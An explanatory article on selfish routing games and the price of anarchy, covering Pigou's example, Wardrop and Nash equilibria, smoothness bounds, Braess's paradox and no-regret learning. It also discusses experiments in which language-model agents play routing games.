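# Selfish Routing Games and the Price of Anarchy as a Test of Language-Model Agents

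## What is a selfish routing game, and what counts as an equilibrium?

A selfish routing game is a mathematical model of traffic in which many agents each pick a route through a network. Every link slows down as it fills, and each agent wants only to keep its own travel time short. The agents may represent drivers or packets of data. Nobody directs them, so the traffic pattern results from their separate choices. The theory deals with which patterns can last and how much time they waste. It began in economics and road engineering and became an active branch of theoretical computer science around 2000. Since 2025, researchers have also run routing games with groups of agents built on large language models (programs that produce text in reply to text) to compare their choices with the theory.

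A network consists of points and the links that join them, and a route is a chain of links from an origin to a destination. Each link has a latency function, which gives the link's travel time or cost as a function of how many agents use it. Theorists usually assume that this function is continuous and never falls as traffic grows, and little else. The latency of a route is the sum of the latencies of its links, and the total latency of a traffic pattern is the sum over all agents. Roughgarden (2002) points out in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* that one can also compute this total by multiplying the traffic on each link by that link's latency and adding the results. The traffic pattern with the lowest total latency is the social optimum.

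### Pigou's two roads and Wardrop's two criteria

The standard first example, which Roughgarden credits in essence to the economist Arthur Pigou, has two roads between the same two places. One is long and wide and always takes 1 hour. The other is short and narrow and takes x hours, where x is the share of all travellers who use it. If everyone takes the narrow road, x is 1 and the trip takes an hour, the same as on the wide road, so nobody has a reason to switch. If fewer people take the narrow road, it is faster, and travellers on the wide road would want to switch to it. The only stable pattern therefore has everyone on the narrow road, with an average travel time of 1 hour.

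A different split of the traffic would lower the total travel time. With a share x on the narrow road, the total is x·x + (1 − x)·1, which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. Half the travellers then spend an hour on the road and half spend thirty minutes, so nobody is worse off than before. Selfish routing gives a total of 1, which is 4/3 of the minimum. It is higher because travellers who join the narrow road slow everybody already on it but consider only their own travel time. The total time spent on that road is x², which grows at the rate 2x, while each traveller's own time there is x. The overall total is lowest when 2x equals the wide road's travel time of 1, but selfish travellers keep joining the narrow road until x equals 1.

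In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), John Glen Wardrop compared these two ways of spreading traffic as general criteria. Under "equal times", all routes in use take the same time, and a single vehicle on any unused route would take longer. Under "minimum average time", the average journey time is as short as possible. Wardrop described the second criterion as the efficient one, but thought equal times "quite a likely one in practice" because traffic should settle where no driver can gain by changing routes. His argument rested on plausibility. No study of a real road network was detailed enough to check it, and he conceded that comfort and the state of the roads also influence drivers. In his invented example with three routes, the efficient pattern was only slightly better than the selfish, equal-times pattern.

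The equal-times pattern is now called a Wardrop equilibrium. Under the usual definition, all used routes take the same time and no unused route is faster. This is slightly looser than the original wording, which required unused routes to be slower. Pigou's example shows why the change was needed, since the empty wide road there takes exactly as long as the full narrow one.

All of this assumes that no single traveller affects congestion. Theorists call such a game nonatomic. A Wardrop equilibrium always exists when latencies are continuous and non-decreasing, and if there are several, they all have the same total latency.

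### A finite number of agents

An atomic game has a finite number of agents, each of which adds noticeably to the congestion on its route. The equilibrium concept for these games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing alone. Every agent chooses a single route in a pure equilibrium, while in a mixed equilibrium at least some agents choose at random with fixed probabilities, and no agent can lower its expected cost by choosing differently.

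Replacing the crowd with a finite number of agents changes the equilibria in Pigou's example. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, gives the version for n agents: the cost to each agent on the narrow road equals the number of agents using it, and the cost to each agent on the wide road is always n. It is still an equilibrium for everyone to take the narrow road, with a total cost of n². It is also an equilibrium for exactly one agent to take the wide road. That agent's cost is n and would stay n after switching, while each of the others has a cost of n − 1, which would rise to n if they moved. The total is then n² − n + 1. For 18 agents, the two kinds of equilibrium have total costs of 324 and 307, against an optimum of 243. One game can therefore have equilibria with different total costs, which cannot happen in the nonatomic case.

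The experiments with language models use finite games of this kind. A language-model agent is a series of separate requests to a model. In each round, the experimenters' program sends the model one request for each agent and gets back a route. The model has no memory between requests, so the prompt, the text of the request, must include anything the agent is to know about earlier rounds. The part of the prompt that reports those rounds is called the state representation. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games*, ran 18 agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o for 40 rounds, with the rules and a record of all earlier rounds in the prompt. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran 50 agents on GPT-5.4 mini. In that study, each prompt contained the rules,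 the agent's own road choices and travel times for the last five days and, in most conditions, a public traffic message. The model does not change during a run, so any learning must come through changes in the prompt.

In the simpler of the two games that Goodyear and colleagues used, eighteen agents choose between two identical roads. An agent's cost is 210 plus 10 for every agent on its road, including itself. In a pure equilibrium, nine agents take each road and everyone has a cost of 300. There are 48,620 ways to split the agents evenly between the roads, and each is an equilibrium. The other game adds a link and so produces Braess's paradox, in which an extra link makes the equilibrium worse for everyone.

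The game is also in equilibrium when every agent tosses a fair coin to choose its road. Each agent then expects half of the other 17 to join it, so its expected cost is 210 + 10 × 9.5 = 305. Goodyear and colleagues call this the game's unique mixed equilibrium, but it is unique only if all agents must use the same strategy. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of other equilibria on two identical roads, in which some agents always take one road, some always take the other, and the rest randomise. For example, eight agents could stay on each road while the remaining two toss coins. In the experiments, therefore, a group that never switches roads and a group that keeps reshuffling can both be in equilibrium.

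Strictly speaking, the right check for a Nash equilibrium with 18 or 50 agents is whether any agent could lower its cost by switching roads, counting the delay its own arrival would add. Wardrop's criterion, that the roads take equal time, can fail even when no agent could gain by switching. Suppose a nineteenth agent joins the game above and the group splits ten to nine. The roads now cost 310 and 300, so Wardrop's condition fails. But an agent that left the slower road would be the tenth on the other, where its cost would also be 310, so the split is a Nash equilibrium. In the game of Goodyear and colleagues, one agent adds 10 to a cost of about 300. In the game that Ezaki and colleagues used, where a road takes 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of agents on it, one agent out of 50 adds 1.6 minutes to a trip of about an hour.

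These effects shrink as a fixed amount of traffic is divided among more agents, and in the limit the two notions of equilibrium agree. If each agent chooses between two identical roads by tossing a coin, the share on one road typically differs from one half by about 12 percentage points with 18 agents, 7 with 50, and less than 2 with 1,000. In the n-agent version of Pigou's example, total travel time in the better equilibrium is 1.26 times the optimum with 18 agents and 1.31 times with 50, and the ratio approaches the nonatomic value of 4/3 as the number of agents grows.

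This took a surprisingly long time to prove in general. Alain Haurie and Patrice Marcotte showed it in 1985 for agents who may divide their traffic over several routes. Igal Milchtaich later treated agents who must choose a single option. According to *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (2018), he showed that if each agent is replaced by m identical copies with the same combined weight, the equilibria generically approach the nonatomic one as m grows. Cominetti and colleagues extended the result to agents of unequal size on general networks and to mixed equilibria. They also found that the limit depends on how agents become "small". If agents keep their full size but each takes part only rarely, the traffic on a link stays random however many potential agents there are, and only its expected value obeys a Wardrop condition, for a suitably modified game. They consider this the more realistic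 model of road traffic, and show traffic counts from Dublin that vary from week to week in roughly that way. An experiment in which the same 18 or 50 agents take part in every round is far from either limit, so Nash equilibrium gives the exact prediction and Wardrop equilibrium is a useful approximation.

### Potential functions, and why a pure equilibrium exists

Routing games with equal-sized agents always have a pure equilibrium. Many other games don't, such as matching pennies, where whoever has just lost wants to change. Robert Rosenthal's proof, published in 1973, uses a potential function, a single quantity that falls whenever one agent switches to a faster route.

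To compute it, take each link and imagine its users arriving one at a time. The first pays the latency for one user, the second the latency for two, and so on up to the number n actually there. Add these up over all links:

Φ = sum over links of [ c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n) ]

where c is the latency function of the link. An agent that leaves a link with n users removes the last term, c(n), which is exactly what it was paying there. An agent that joins a link with m users adds c(m + 1), exactly what it will now pay. The change in Φ therefore equals the change in that one agent's cost. This holds for longer routes too, since links that the old and new routes share drop out of the comparison.

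In Pigou's example with four agents, the travel time on the narrow road equals the number of agents using it, and the travel time on the wide road is always 4. Suppose all four start on the wide road and move to the narrow road one at a time.

| On narrow road | On wide road | Saving of the agent that just moved | Potential Φ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | – | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 13 |
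| 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 16 |

When the third agent moves, its own cost drops from 4 to 3, and Φ drops from 11 to 10. The fourth agent's move changes neither its own cost nor Φ. Both of the last two rows are equilibria. The total cost falls until the agents are evenly split and then climbs back to its starting value, while Φ never rises. Selfish agents are in effect minimising Φ together, rather than the total cost.

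Every switch that helps the agent making it lowers Φ, so no arrangement of agents can occur twice. Because there are finitely many arrangements, the switching must eventually stop, and it can stop only where no agent can gain by moving alone. A pure Nash equilibrium therefore exists. This argument assumes that agents are of equal size; Cominetti and colleagues note that with unequal sizes, only a mixed equilibrium is guaranteed. It also assumes that agents move one at a time. If they all react at once to yesterday's traffic, they can move the jam from one road to the other, so a group may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists.

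The nonatomic game also has a potential, and it is the older of the two. It comes from Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955). Because agents are infinitely small, the step-by-step sum for each link becomes the area under its latency curve from zero to the actual flow. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) explains why the traffic pattern with the smallest total area is an equilibrium. If a used route had a higher latency than another route, moving a tiny amount of traffic to the faster one would reduce the total area by that amount times the difference in latency, so the area could not have been the smallest. In Pigou's example, the area x²/2 + (1 − x) is smallest at the equilibrium, x = 1, whereas the total latency x² + (1 − x) is smallest at x = 1/2. The potential is useful to planners because minimising it is a convex problem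 that computers can solve efficiently even for large road networks.

### The price of anarchy and the inefficiency ratio

The ratio of 4/3 in Pigou's example compares an equilibrium with the optimum. *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed making such a comparison a general measure of how well a system without central control works. The measure is the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the cost of the social optimum. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou chose the worst equilibrium because they wanted to know how much a system loses when nobody can steer the agents towards a better one. Earlier work had mostly compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which is the natural choice if someone can steer them.

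Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou called this ratio the coordination ratio, and Papadimitriou introduced its current name, the price of anarchy, in 2001. The journal version of their paper (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) still defines social cost as the expected load on the busiest link, whereas the routing literature after Roughgarden generally uses the total cost over all agents. On many identical parallel links, the busiest-link measure gives a price of anarchy that grows without limit as links are added, even though every agent's expected cost stays below twice the optimum. From here on, the price of anarchy means the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost of the social optimum. How large it can get depends mainly on how steep the latency functions are.

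An experimenter can also divide the total travel time that results from the agents' choices by the total travel time at the social optimum. This inefficiency ratio resembles the price of anarchy but does not require an equilibrium, so treating it as an estimate of the price of anarchy can be badly misleading, as the 50-agent game shows. In one condition, Ezaki and colleagues gave their agents a daily message that named the less crowded road and warned that others might switch to it. About 96% of the agents ended up on the other road, and the average trip took 95 minutes, compared with 60 for an even split, which gives an inefficiency ratio of about 1.58.

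The price of anarchy of the same game is barely above 1. At a Nash equilibrium, an agent's expected travel time is at most the average of its expected times on the two roads. The other 49 agents are split between the roads, so a road holds 24.5 of them on average, or 25.5 agents including this one. That gives a travel time of 60.8 minutes, which is also the expected time at the equilibrium where every agent chooses by tossing a fair coin. No equilibrium is worse, so the price of anarchy is 60.8/60, or about 1.01. The jam that Ezaki and colleagues observed was far from an equilibrium. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road needed 95.2 minutes and could have cut that to 26.4 by switching alone, so selfishness in the game-theoretic sense does not explain the wasted time.

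An outcome can also be optimal without being an equilibrium. When the four agents in the table above split evenly, their inefficiency ratio is exactly 1, the best possible, but either agent on the wide road could save one unit by switching roads.

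## How much worse than the best routing can an equilibrium be?

In Pigou's example, the total latency of selfish routing is 4/3 of the minimum. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that if all latencies are affine, meaning that they have the form ax + b with a and b not negative, the total latency of a Wardrop equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the social optimum. This holds in every network, however many origins, destinations and overlapping routes it has. The limit is higher when latencies rise more steeply, and also in atomic games.

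### Why 4/3 is the limit for affine latencies

In *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004) gave a proof that takes only a few lines. It compares the equilibrium with any other routing of the same travellers. For each link, let f be the traffic at equilibrium and x the traffic in the other routing.

Start by freezing every link's travel time at its equilibrium value, c(f). At these times every traveller is already on a fastest route, so no rearrangement can lower the total:

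sum of c(f)·f ≤ sum of c(f)·x

The left side is the total latency at equilibrium. The right side is not yet the true total of the other pattern, because travel times would change once people moved. For an affine latency, the correction on each link is easy to write down:

(af + b)·x = (ax + b)·x + a·x(f − x)

Here (ax + b)·x is the link's actual cost in the other pattern, and a·x(f − x) is the error from using the frozen time. The numbers x and f − x add up to f, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so x(f − x) is at most f²/4. The error is therefore at most af²/4, which is no more than a quarter of the link's equilibrium cost, (af + b)·f.

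Adding up all links gives

equilibrium total ≤ other total + ¼ · equilibrium total

so three quarters of the equilibrium total is at most the total of any other pattern, including the social optimum. That is the 4/3 bound.

Every step holds with equality in Pigou's example, because the optimum leaves exactly half of the equilibrium traffic on the narrow road and that road takes no time when empty. A more realistic road takes some time even when empty, which lowers the ratio. If the narrow road takes b hours when empty and 1 hour when everyone uses it, the ratio is 4/(3 + b), or 1.14 when b = 0.5.

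Roughgarden and Tardos's original proof is longer, but it shows more clearly where the three quarters come from. Suppose only half of the travellers on each route set out. One more traveller on a link with traffic x adds 2ax + b to the total travel time, and at x = f/2 this equals af + b, the link's travel time at equilibrium. An extra traveller therefore adds the same amount on every used route and at least as much on any other, so the halved pattern is the best way to route half of the travellers. Its total travel time is at least a quarter of the equilibrium total, since there are half as many travellers and their travel times have dropped by at most half. Each remaining traveller adds at least the equilibrium travel time, so together they add at least half of the equilibrium total. The best routing of all the travellers therefore has at least three quarters of the equilibrium total.

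### Steeper latencies, and why the shape of the network does not matter

For other latency functions, only the size of the error changes. The error on each link is x·(c(f) − c(x)). Let β be the largest fraction of the link's equilibrium cost, c(f)·f, that this error can reach for a given class of latency functions. The same addition then shows that the equilibrium costs at most 1/(1 − β) times the optimum. For affine functions, β is 1/4. The calculation does not depend on how the links connect.

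The bound is also exact. Suppose the link that produces β runs parallel to a road that always takes c(f), where f and x are the traffic levels that produce β. With total traffic f, everyone using the variable link is an equilibrium, and the total travel time is c(f)·f. Moving all but x of the travellers to the constant road saves x·(c(f) − c(x)), which is a fraction β of that total. Two parallel roads can therefore be as bad as any network, provided that the permitted latencies include constants. Roughgarden first proved this in general, and Correa and colleagues later proved it under weaker assumptions about the latency functions.

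The price of anarchy for polynomial latencies therefore follows from Pigou's two-road example, with the narrow road's latency changed from x to a higher power of x. Everyone still takes the narrow road at equilibrium, so the average trip takes an hour.

| Latency of the narrow road (hours) | Share of travellers on it at the optimum | Its travel time at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
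| x | 50% | 30 minutes | 1.333 |
| x² | 58% | 20 minutes | 1.626 |
| x³ | 63% | 15 minutes | 1.896 |
| x⁴ | 67% | 12 minutes | 2.151 |

With x⁴, sending a third of the travellers the long way cuts everyone else's trip from 60 minutes to 12. When latency rises more steeply, fewer travellers need to take the long way and the others save more time, so selfish routing wastes more time. For polynomials of degree p with no negative coefficients, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to p/ln p, so no single bound covers all degrees. Degree 4 matters in practice because traffic engineers often model roads with a formula of that degree from the US Bureau of Public Roads.

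Roughgarden and Tardos also showed that, for any continuous latency functions that never decrease, the total latency at equilibrium is no more than that of the best routing of twice as much traffic. Correa and colleagues showed that when links have hard capacity limits, a network can have several equilibria with different total latencies, and the worst can be arbitrarily worse than the best routing even if latencies are affine. The best equilibrium still obeys the bound that holds without capacity limits.

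### A finite number of agents

Experiments have 18 or 50 agents, so their routing games are atomic. For atomic games with affine latencies, the limit rises from 4/3 to 5/2. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, and Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005), in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, proved this independently.

The proof by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias is easiest to follow when each link's latency equals its number of users. Let n be the number of agents on a link at equilibrium and m the number at the optimum. No agent can gain by switching alone to its optimal route, and if it did switch, each link there would have at most n + 1 users. Adding up this comparison over all agents gives

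equilibrium total ≤ sum of m(n + 1)

For whole numbers, m(n + 1) is never more than (5/3)m² + (1/3)n². A link's total delay is m² at the optimum and n² at equilibrium, so summing over all links shows that the equilibrium total is at most 5/3 of the optimum plus a third of itself, which makes it at most 5/2 of the optimum. The 1 in n + 1 is the delay that an agent would cause itself by joining a new link. This term disappears when travellers are infinitely small. When there are few agents, the term can keep them all in a bad pattern, because a route that would be fast if everyone switched is not fast for the first agent to switch.

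Awerbuch and colleagues give a small network in which this happens. It has three points, U, V and W, and four agents, who travel from U to V, from U to W, from V to W and from W to V. Each of these direct links takes as many minutes as it has users, and the links back to U take no time. If everyone goes direct, each trip takes 1 minute and the total is 4. But there is also an equilibrium in which every agent detours through the third point. The two agents that start at U then need 3 minutes each and the others 2 each, for a total of 10. If the agent going from U to V switched to the direct link, it would join two others there and still need 3 minutes.

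With agents of unequal size, the limit is slightly higher, about 2.618. For polynomial latencies of degree d, it grows roughly as d^d, much faster than in the nonatomic case. These figures are for the worst equilibrium. *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005) showed that the best equilibrium of an atomic game with affine latencies has a total latency at most 1.6 times the optimum.

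The shape of the network does matter here. Hao and Michini (2020), in *The Price of Anarchy in Series-Parallel Network Congestion Games*, studied games in which all agents share one origin and one destination, as in the main language-model experiments. The limit for such games is still 5/2 in general. It is at most 2 if one can build the network by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side, and at most 4/3 if, in addition, every end-to-end joining adds only a single link. Two parallel roads meet both conditions, but the network of Braess's paradox meets neither because its bridge crosses from one route to the other.

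### Smoothness, and agents that never settle

The proof of the 5/2 bound uses the equilibrium only once, to establish that no agent gains by switching alone to its optimal route. The rest is an inequality that holds for any two patterns of traffic. Roughgarden later made this inequality into a general condition called smoothness. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, state it as follows. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two patterns A and B,

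sum over agents of (the agent's cost if it alone switches from its route in A to its route in B) ≤ λ · total cost of B + μ · total cost of A

If A is a Nash equilibrium, the left side is at least the total cost of A, so the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ). Atomic games with affine latencies have λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the bound is 5/2. The nonatomic version has λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, so the bound is 4/3.

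Because the condition covers all patterns, it also applies to agents who keep changing routes. Consider a game repeated over many rounds, and apply the inequality to each round, with the social optimum as B. What an agent could have saved by always taking its optimal route is at most its external regret, the saving from keeping to the best single route throughout. Averaging over the rounds gives, for affine latencies,

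average total cost ≤ 5/2 · optimum + 3/2 · (sum of the agents' average regrets per round)

Agents with no regret therefore stay within the 5/2 bound on average, even if no single round is an equilibrium. The same reasoning extends the 5/2 bound to mixed equilibria, for which Christodoulou and Koutsoupias had first proved a weaker bound of 2.618.

A general bound like this is of little use for judging a particular experiment. In the two-road game of Ezaki and colleagues, the worst outcome is for all 50 agents to take the same road. The trip then takes 100 minutes instead of 60, a ratio of 1.67, so no behaviour could exceed the 5/2 bound. To tell whether a group did badly, one has to work out the equilibria and the optimum of the game it played.

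### Worst-case equilibria are fragile

In the four-agent network above, every agent is exactly indifferent between its detour and the direct link. Hill and colleagues proved in September 2026 that the same is true of every game that reaches the highest possible price of anarchy for a given number of agents and a given set of convex cost functions from which to build the links. In every such game, each agent's cost would stay exactly the same if it alone switched to its optimal route. The result holds with or without tolls that depend only on the link.

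Such an equilibrium can collapse easily. Suppose the agent going from U to V switches to the direct link, which leaves its travel time unchanged. The detour of the agent from W to V now takes 3 minutes, so that agent switches to its own direct link, which is empty and takes only 1. The agent from U to W can then cut its trip from 3 minutes to 2 by going direct, after which the last agent saves a minute by doing the same. These four moves reduce the total travel time from 10 minutes to the optimum of 4.

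Hill and colleagues also examined what happens when agents do prefer their equilibrium routes. Their measure, the stability margin, is the sum of what each agent would lose by switching alone to its optimal route, divided by the total cost at equilibrium. A simple smoothness argument from earlier work shows that with a margin of S, the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ + S), or 1 if the formula gives less. For affine latencies, a margin of 0.1 lowers this cap from 2.5 to about 2.17. Hill and colleagues computed tighter caps by linear programming, and in their examples these also fall as the margin grows.

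They conclude that games with worst-case equilibria must be finely tuned and are probably rare, and that some randomness in agents' choices should be enough to escape them. This seems right for games that reach the bound exactly. But a game just short of it can have a bad equilibrium that agents prefer by a tiny amount, and whether they stay there depends on how sensitive they are to small differences in cost.

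### Braess's paradox with 18 agents

A bad equilibrium can also be very stable. Dietrich Braess described the best-known case in 1968, and Goodyear and colleagues later gave a version of it to language-model agents. Eighteen agents travel from O to D through one of two intermediate points, L and R. The links O–L and R–D each cost an agent 10 times the number of agents on that link, and the links L–D and O–R always cost 210. With only the two outer routes, O-L-D and O-R-D, this is the earlier game of two identical roads, in which an even split costs each agent 300.

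Adding a zero-cost bridge from L to R opens a new route, O-L-R-D, which avoids both of the links that cost 210. The table shows what happens as more agents take this route, with the rest split evenly between the outer routes.

| Agents on the bridge route | Agents on each outer route | Cost of the bridge route | Cost of an outer route | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | – | 300 | 5,400 |
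| 2 | 8 | 200 | 310 | 5,360 |
| 4 | 7 | 220 | 320 | 5,360 |
| 8 | 5 | 260 | 340 | 5,480 |
| 12 | 3 | 300 | 360 | 5,760 |
| 18 | 0 | 360 | – | 6,480 |

The total cost is lowest when two to four agents use the bridge. It is then 5,360, or about 298 per agent, slightly less than the 300 each agent incurred before the bridge opened. Beyond four, each additional agent on the bridge raises the others' costs by more than it lowers its own. Once more than twelve agents use the bridge, even their own costs exceed 300.

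No agent has a reason to stop using the bridge, though. An agent that switches from O-L-D to the bridge route still uses O–L, but replaces the link that costs 210 with R–D, which costs at most 10 × 18 = 180 even with every agent on it. The switch therefore saves at least 30 whatever the others do, and the same is true for an agent on O-R-D. The bridge route is thus strictly dominant, and in the only equilibrium all 18 agents take it at a cost of 360 each. The price of anarchy is 6,480/5,360, or about 1.21.

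With 18 agents, the bridge route is always better than the alternatives. Goodyear and colleagues call it weakly dominant, meaning never worse and sometimes better, which would be correct with 21 agents, when R–D could also cost 210. The equilibrium would then cost 420 per agent, the price of anarchy would be 1.33, nearly the nonatomic limit, and every agent would be indifferent about leaving the bridge. With 18 agents, a single agent that left the bridge would raise its own cost from 360 to 390, so random switching does not break up this equilibrium as it does the one in the four-agent network. Agents that avoid the bridge in an experiment are choosing a higher-cost route in every round.

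The 4/3 bound also limits how much a new link can increase total latency, as Correa and colleagues point out. Every traffic pattern that was possible before the link opened is still possible afterwards, so total latency at the new optimum is no higher than at the old equilibrium. In a nonatomic game with affine latencies, a new link can therefore raise total latency at equilibrium by at most a third, and here it raises it by a fifth.

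### Worst cases and real traffic

It is hard to measure how much selfish routing wastes in a real city, because computing the optimum requires knowing everybody's trips and the latency function of every road. In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) tried to avoid this problem with data from Singapore, where students carried sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. The analysis covered the morning trips to school of 15,875 students and used travel times from Google's route planner in place of the optimum.

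Recorded travel time was between 1.11 and 1.22 times the planner's. The lower figure uses the planner's times for heavy traffic. This is a weak test because it compares each traveller's time with that of the fastest route they could have taken alone, given everyone else's congestion. In the equilibrium of Pigou's example, the comparison would give exactly 1 because nobody has a faster route, even though total travel time is a third higher than under the best routing.

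A revised version from later the same year, *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), compares recorded travel times only with free-flow times, which are travel times on nearly empty roads. No routing plan can produce shorter times than these, so the ratio of recorded to free-flow time is an upper limit on the inefficiency ratio. It was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars. The journal version, *Routing Games in the Wild* (2022), calls this measure the Free-flow Index.

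The two 2017 versions reach nearly opposite conclusions from data on the same commuters. The earlier one found "remarkable proximity" to theoretical values such as 4/3. The later one reported "a large mismatch" with the worst-case ratio of 2.151 for latencies of degree 4, and estimated that Singapore would lose another 730,000 hours a day if the ratio were that high. Neither comparison tests the theory, because a worst-case bound is compatible with any value below it. The figure for cars, 86% above free-flow time, is the most relevant to routing games, because 57% of the students used public transport, where crowding slows the trip much less. Selfish routing might account for much of that excess or none of it, since even a perfectly planned city has some congestion.

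It is also unclear whether the students were at an equilibrium. Among those who always used the same means of transport, about 94% kept to the same route. But Monnot and colleagues also compared students who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time, by the same type of transport. Those who were not the fastest in their group took on average 6 minutes longer than the one who was, and the average trip lasted about 29 minutes. So the students' habits were stable, but many could apparently have done better by switching to a faster route, unless they cared about something other than time. In about half of the groups that recurred on several days, the same student was always the fastest, but with an average of only about two and a half trips per group, chance could explain much of that.

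The price of anarchy also depends on the amount of traffic. In the Braess network, the equilibrium is optimal with up to about ten agents, because all of them should use the bridge anyway. The bridge starts to do harm at 15 agents, and the price of anarchy peaks at 21 agents. With 42 or more, nobody takes the bridge and the equilibrium is optimal again. Monnot and colleagues cite theoretical work that found that the price of anarchy generally approaches 1 as traffic grows. But in some networks with specially chosen latencies, selfish routing stays inefficient in both very light and very heavy traffic.

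Monnot and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust the price of anarchy as a measure of how well a city's traffic works. With 42 agents in the Braess network, the price of anarchy is exactly 1, yet each agent's travel cost is 420, compared with 20 for an agent travelling alone.

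## Should agents that learn from experience be expected to reach equilibrium?

In a routing game with equal-sized agents who take turns, any sequence of improving switches ends at a pure equilibrium, because every switch lowers the potential function. In the experiments with language models, as in most real traffic, the agents all choose at the same time. They may then never settle, depending on how strongly each reacts to what it has seen.

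### Taking turns and moving together

On the two identical roads in the game of Goodyear and colleagues, each agent's cost is 210 plus 10 for every agent on its road. If 13 of the 18 agents start on the right-hand road and they switch one at a time, the first to switch cuts its cost from 340 to 270, the second from 330 to 280, the third from 320 to 290 and the fourth from 310 to 300. Each road then has nine agents, and nobody can gain by moving.

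The outcome is very different if all agents simultaneously choose their best reply to the previous round.

| Round | Agents on the left | Agents on the right | Cost on the left | Cost on the right | Best reply for every agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13 | 260 | 340 | left |
| 2 | 18 | 0 | 390 | – | right |
| 3 | 0 | 18 | – | 390 | left |
| 4 | 18 | 0 | 390 | – | right |

Each agent on the right correctly works out what it could save by moving alone, but the others on its road move too. The agents keep swinging between the roads forever, at 1.3 times the optimal total cost. Any uneven split starts the swing. With ten agents on one road and eight on the other, an agent on the busier road would save only 10 by switching alone, but all ten switch.

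Goodyear and colleagues note that best-response dynamics converge in their game, and describe these dynamics as each agent replying to the last round of play. But convergence is guaranteed only if agents take turns. Their program queries the agents one after another but shows them only completed rounds, so the agents in effect choose simultaneously. This makes no difference in the Braess network, because the bridge route is best whatever the other agents do. Simultaneous best replies therefore put all 18 agents on it after one round.

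### Regret, and two rules for learning

Agents can also learn from the whole history instead of the last round. The standard measure of how well they do so is external regret, which compares an agent's costs with those of the best single route in hindsight. Over T rounds,

external regret = sum of c_t(route chosen in round t) − min over routes r of [ sum of c_t(r) ]

where c_t(r) is what route r would have cost the agent in round t, given the others' choices.

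In the endless swing, every agent has a cost of 390 per round. An agent that had stayed on the left would have had a cost of 390 in half the rounds and 220 in the other half, when it was the only user. That averages 305, so its external regret is 85 per round. Its per-round regret is 170, because that measure compares its cost with the best route in each round. Average per-round regret is never smaller than external regret, and it can stay high when external regret is zero. For example, it is an equilibrium for all 18 agents to choose routes by tossing fair coins, but each could still lower its cost by about 17 per round on average by switching after seeing where the others went.

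A learning rule has no regret if its average external regret per round goes to zero for every sequence of costs. Such a rule has to randomise, because an opponent who could predict which of two routes the agent would take could give that route a high cost and the other a cost of zero in every round. The agent would then incur the high cost every time, while always taking the better of the two routes would have at most half the total cost.

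The best-known such rule is the multiplicative-weights update. Each agent keeps a weight w for every route, starting at 1, and picks a route with probability

p = w / (sum of all weights)

After the round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller the more the route would have cost:

new w = w · e^(−η · cost)

The learning rate η sets the step size. Goodyear and colleagues ran this rule on their networks with η = 0.75 and divided costs by 400 to bring them between 0 and 1. After a first round with 13 agents on the right, each of them would lower its probability of going right from 50% to about 47%, instead of switching outright.

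Multiplicative weights requires full feedback, meaning the cost of every route, including those not taken. A driver often learns only the travel time of the route driven, which is called bandit feedback. The EXP3 rule deals with this by reserving a share γ of the probability for exploring all k routes equally:

p = (1 − γ) · w / (sum of all weights) + γ/k

The agent then updates the weights using an estimated cost for each route. For the chosen route, the estimate is the observed cost divided by p, the probability of choosing that route. For all other routes, it is zero. Dividing by p gives the cost of a rarely chosen route more weight when it is observed, so the estimates are right on average.

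In the Braess network, an average of 13.9 of the 18 agents took the bridge over 40 rounds under multiplicative weights, and 13.8 did under EXP3. Neither average shows that the rules fail to find the equilibrium. With these settings, the multiplicative-weights formula puts about 17 agents on the bridge by the last round, and the average is lower because the agents start with equal probabilities. The EXP3 average is odd because Goodyear and colleagues give γ as 0.75, and with three routes the standard formula then limits each route's probability to one half. At most nine agents would take the bridge on average, so their simulation probably explored much less than a γ of 0.75 implies.

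### What low regret guarantees

If all agents have no regret, the record of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over whole traffic patterns in which no agent could lower its expected cost by committing to one route before the pattern is drawn. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies, but so do many patterns of play that look nothing like one. For example, the 18 agents on the two identical roads could split evenly except in every eighteenth round, when they all take the same road, alternating between left and right. If each agent spent equal time on both roads, its average cost would be 305, the same as if it had stayed on either road throughout.

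Low regret nevertheless limits how bad the average can be. As in the 50-agent game, an agent's costs on the two roads have the same average however the others split. Here that average is 305, so the better road costs it at most 305 per round over the whole run, which gives

average cost ≤ 305 + average external regret per round

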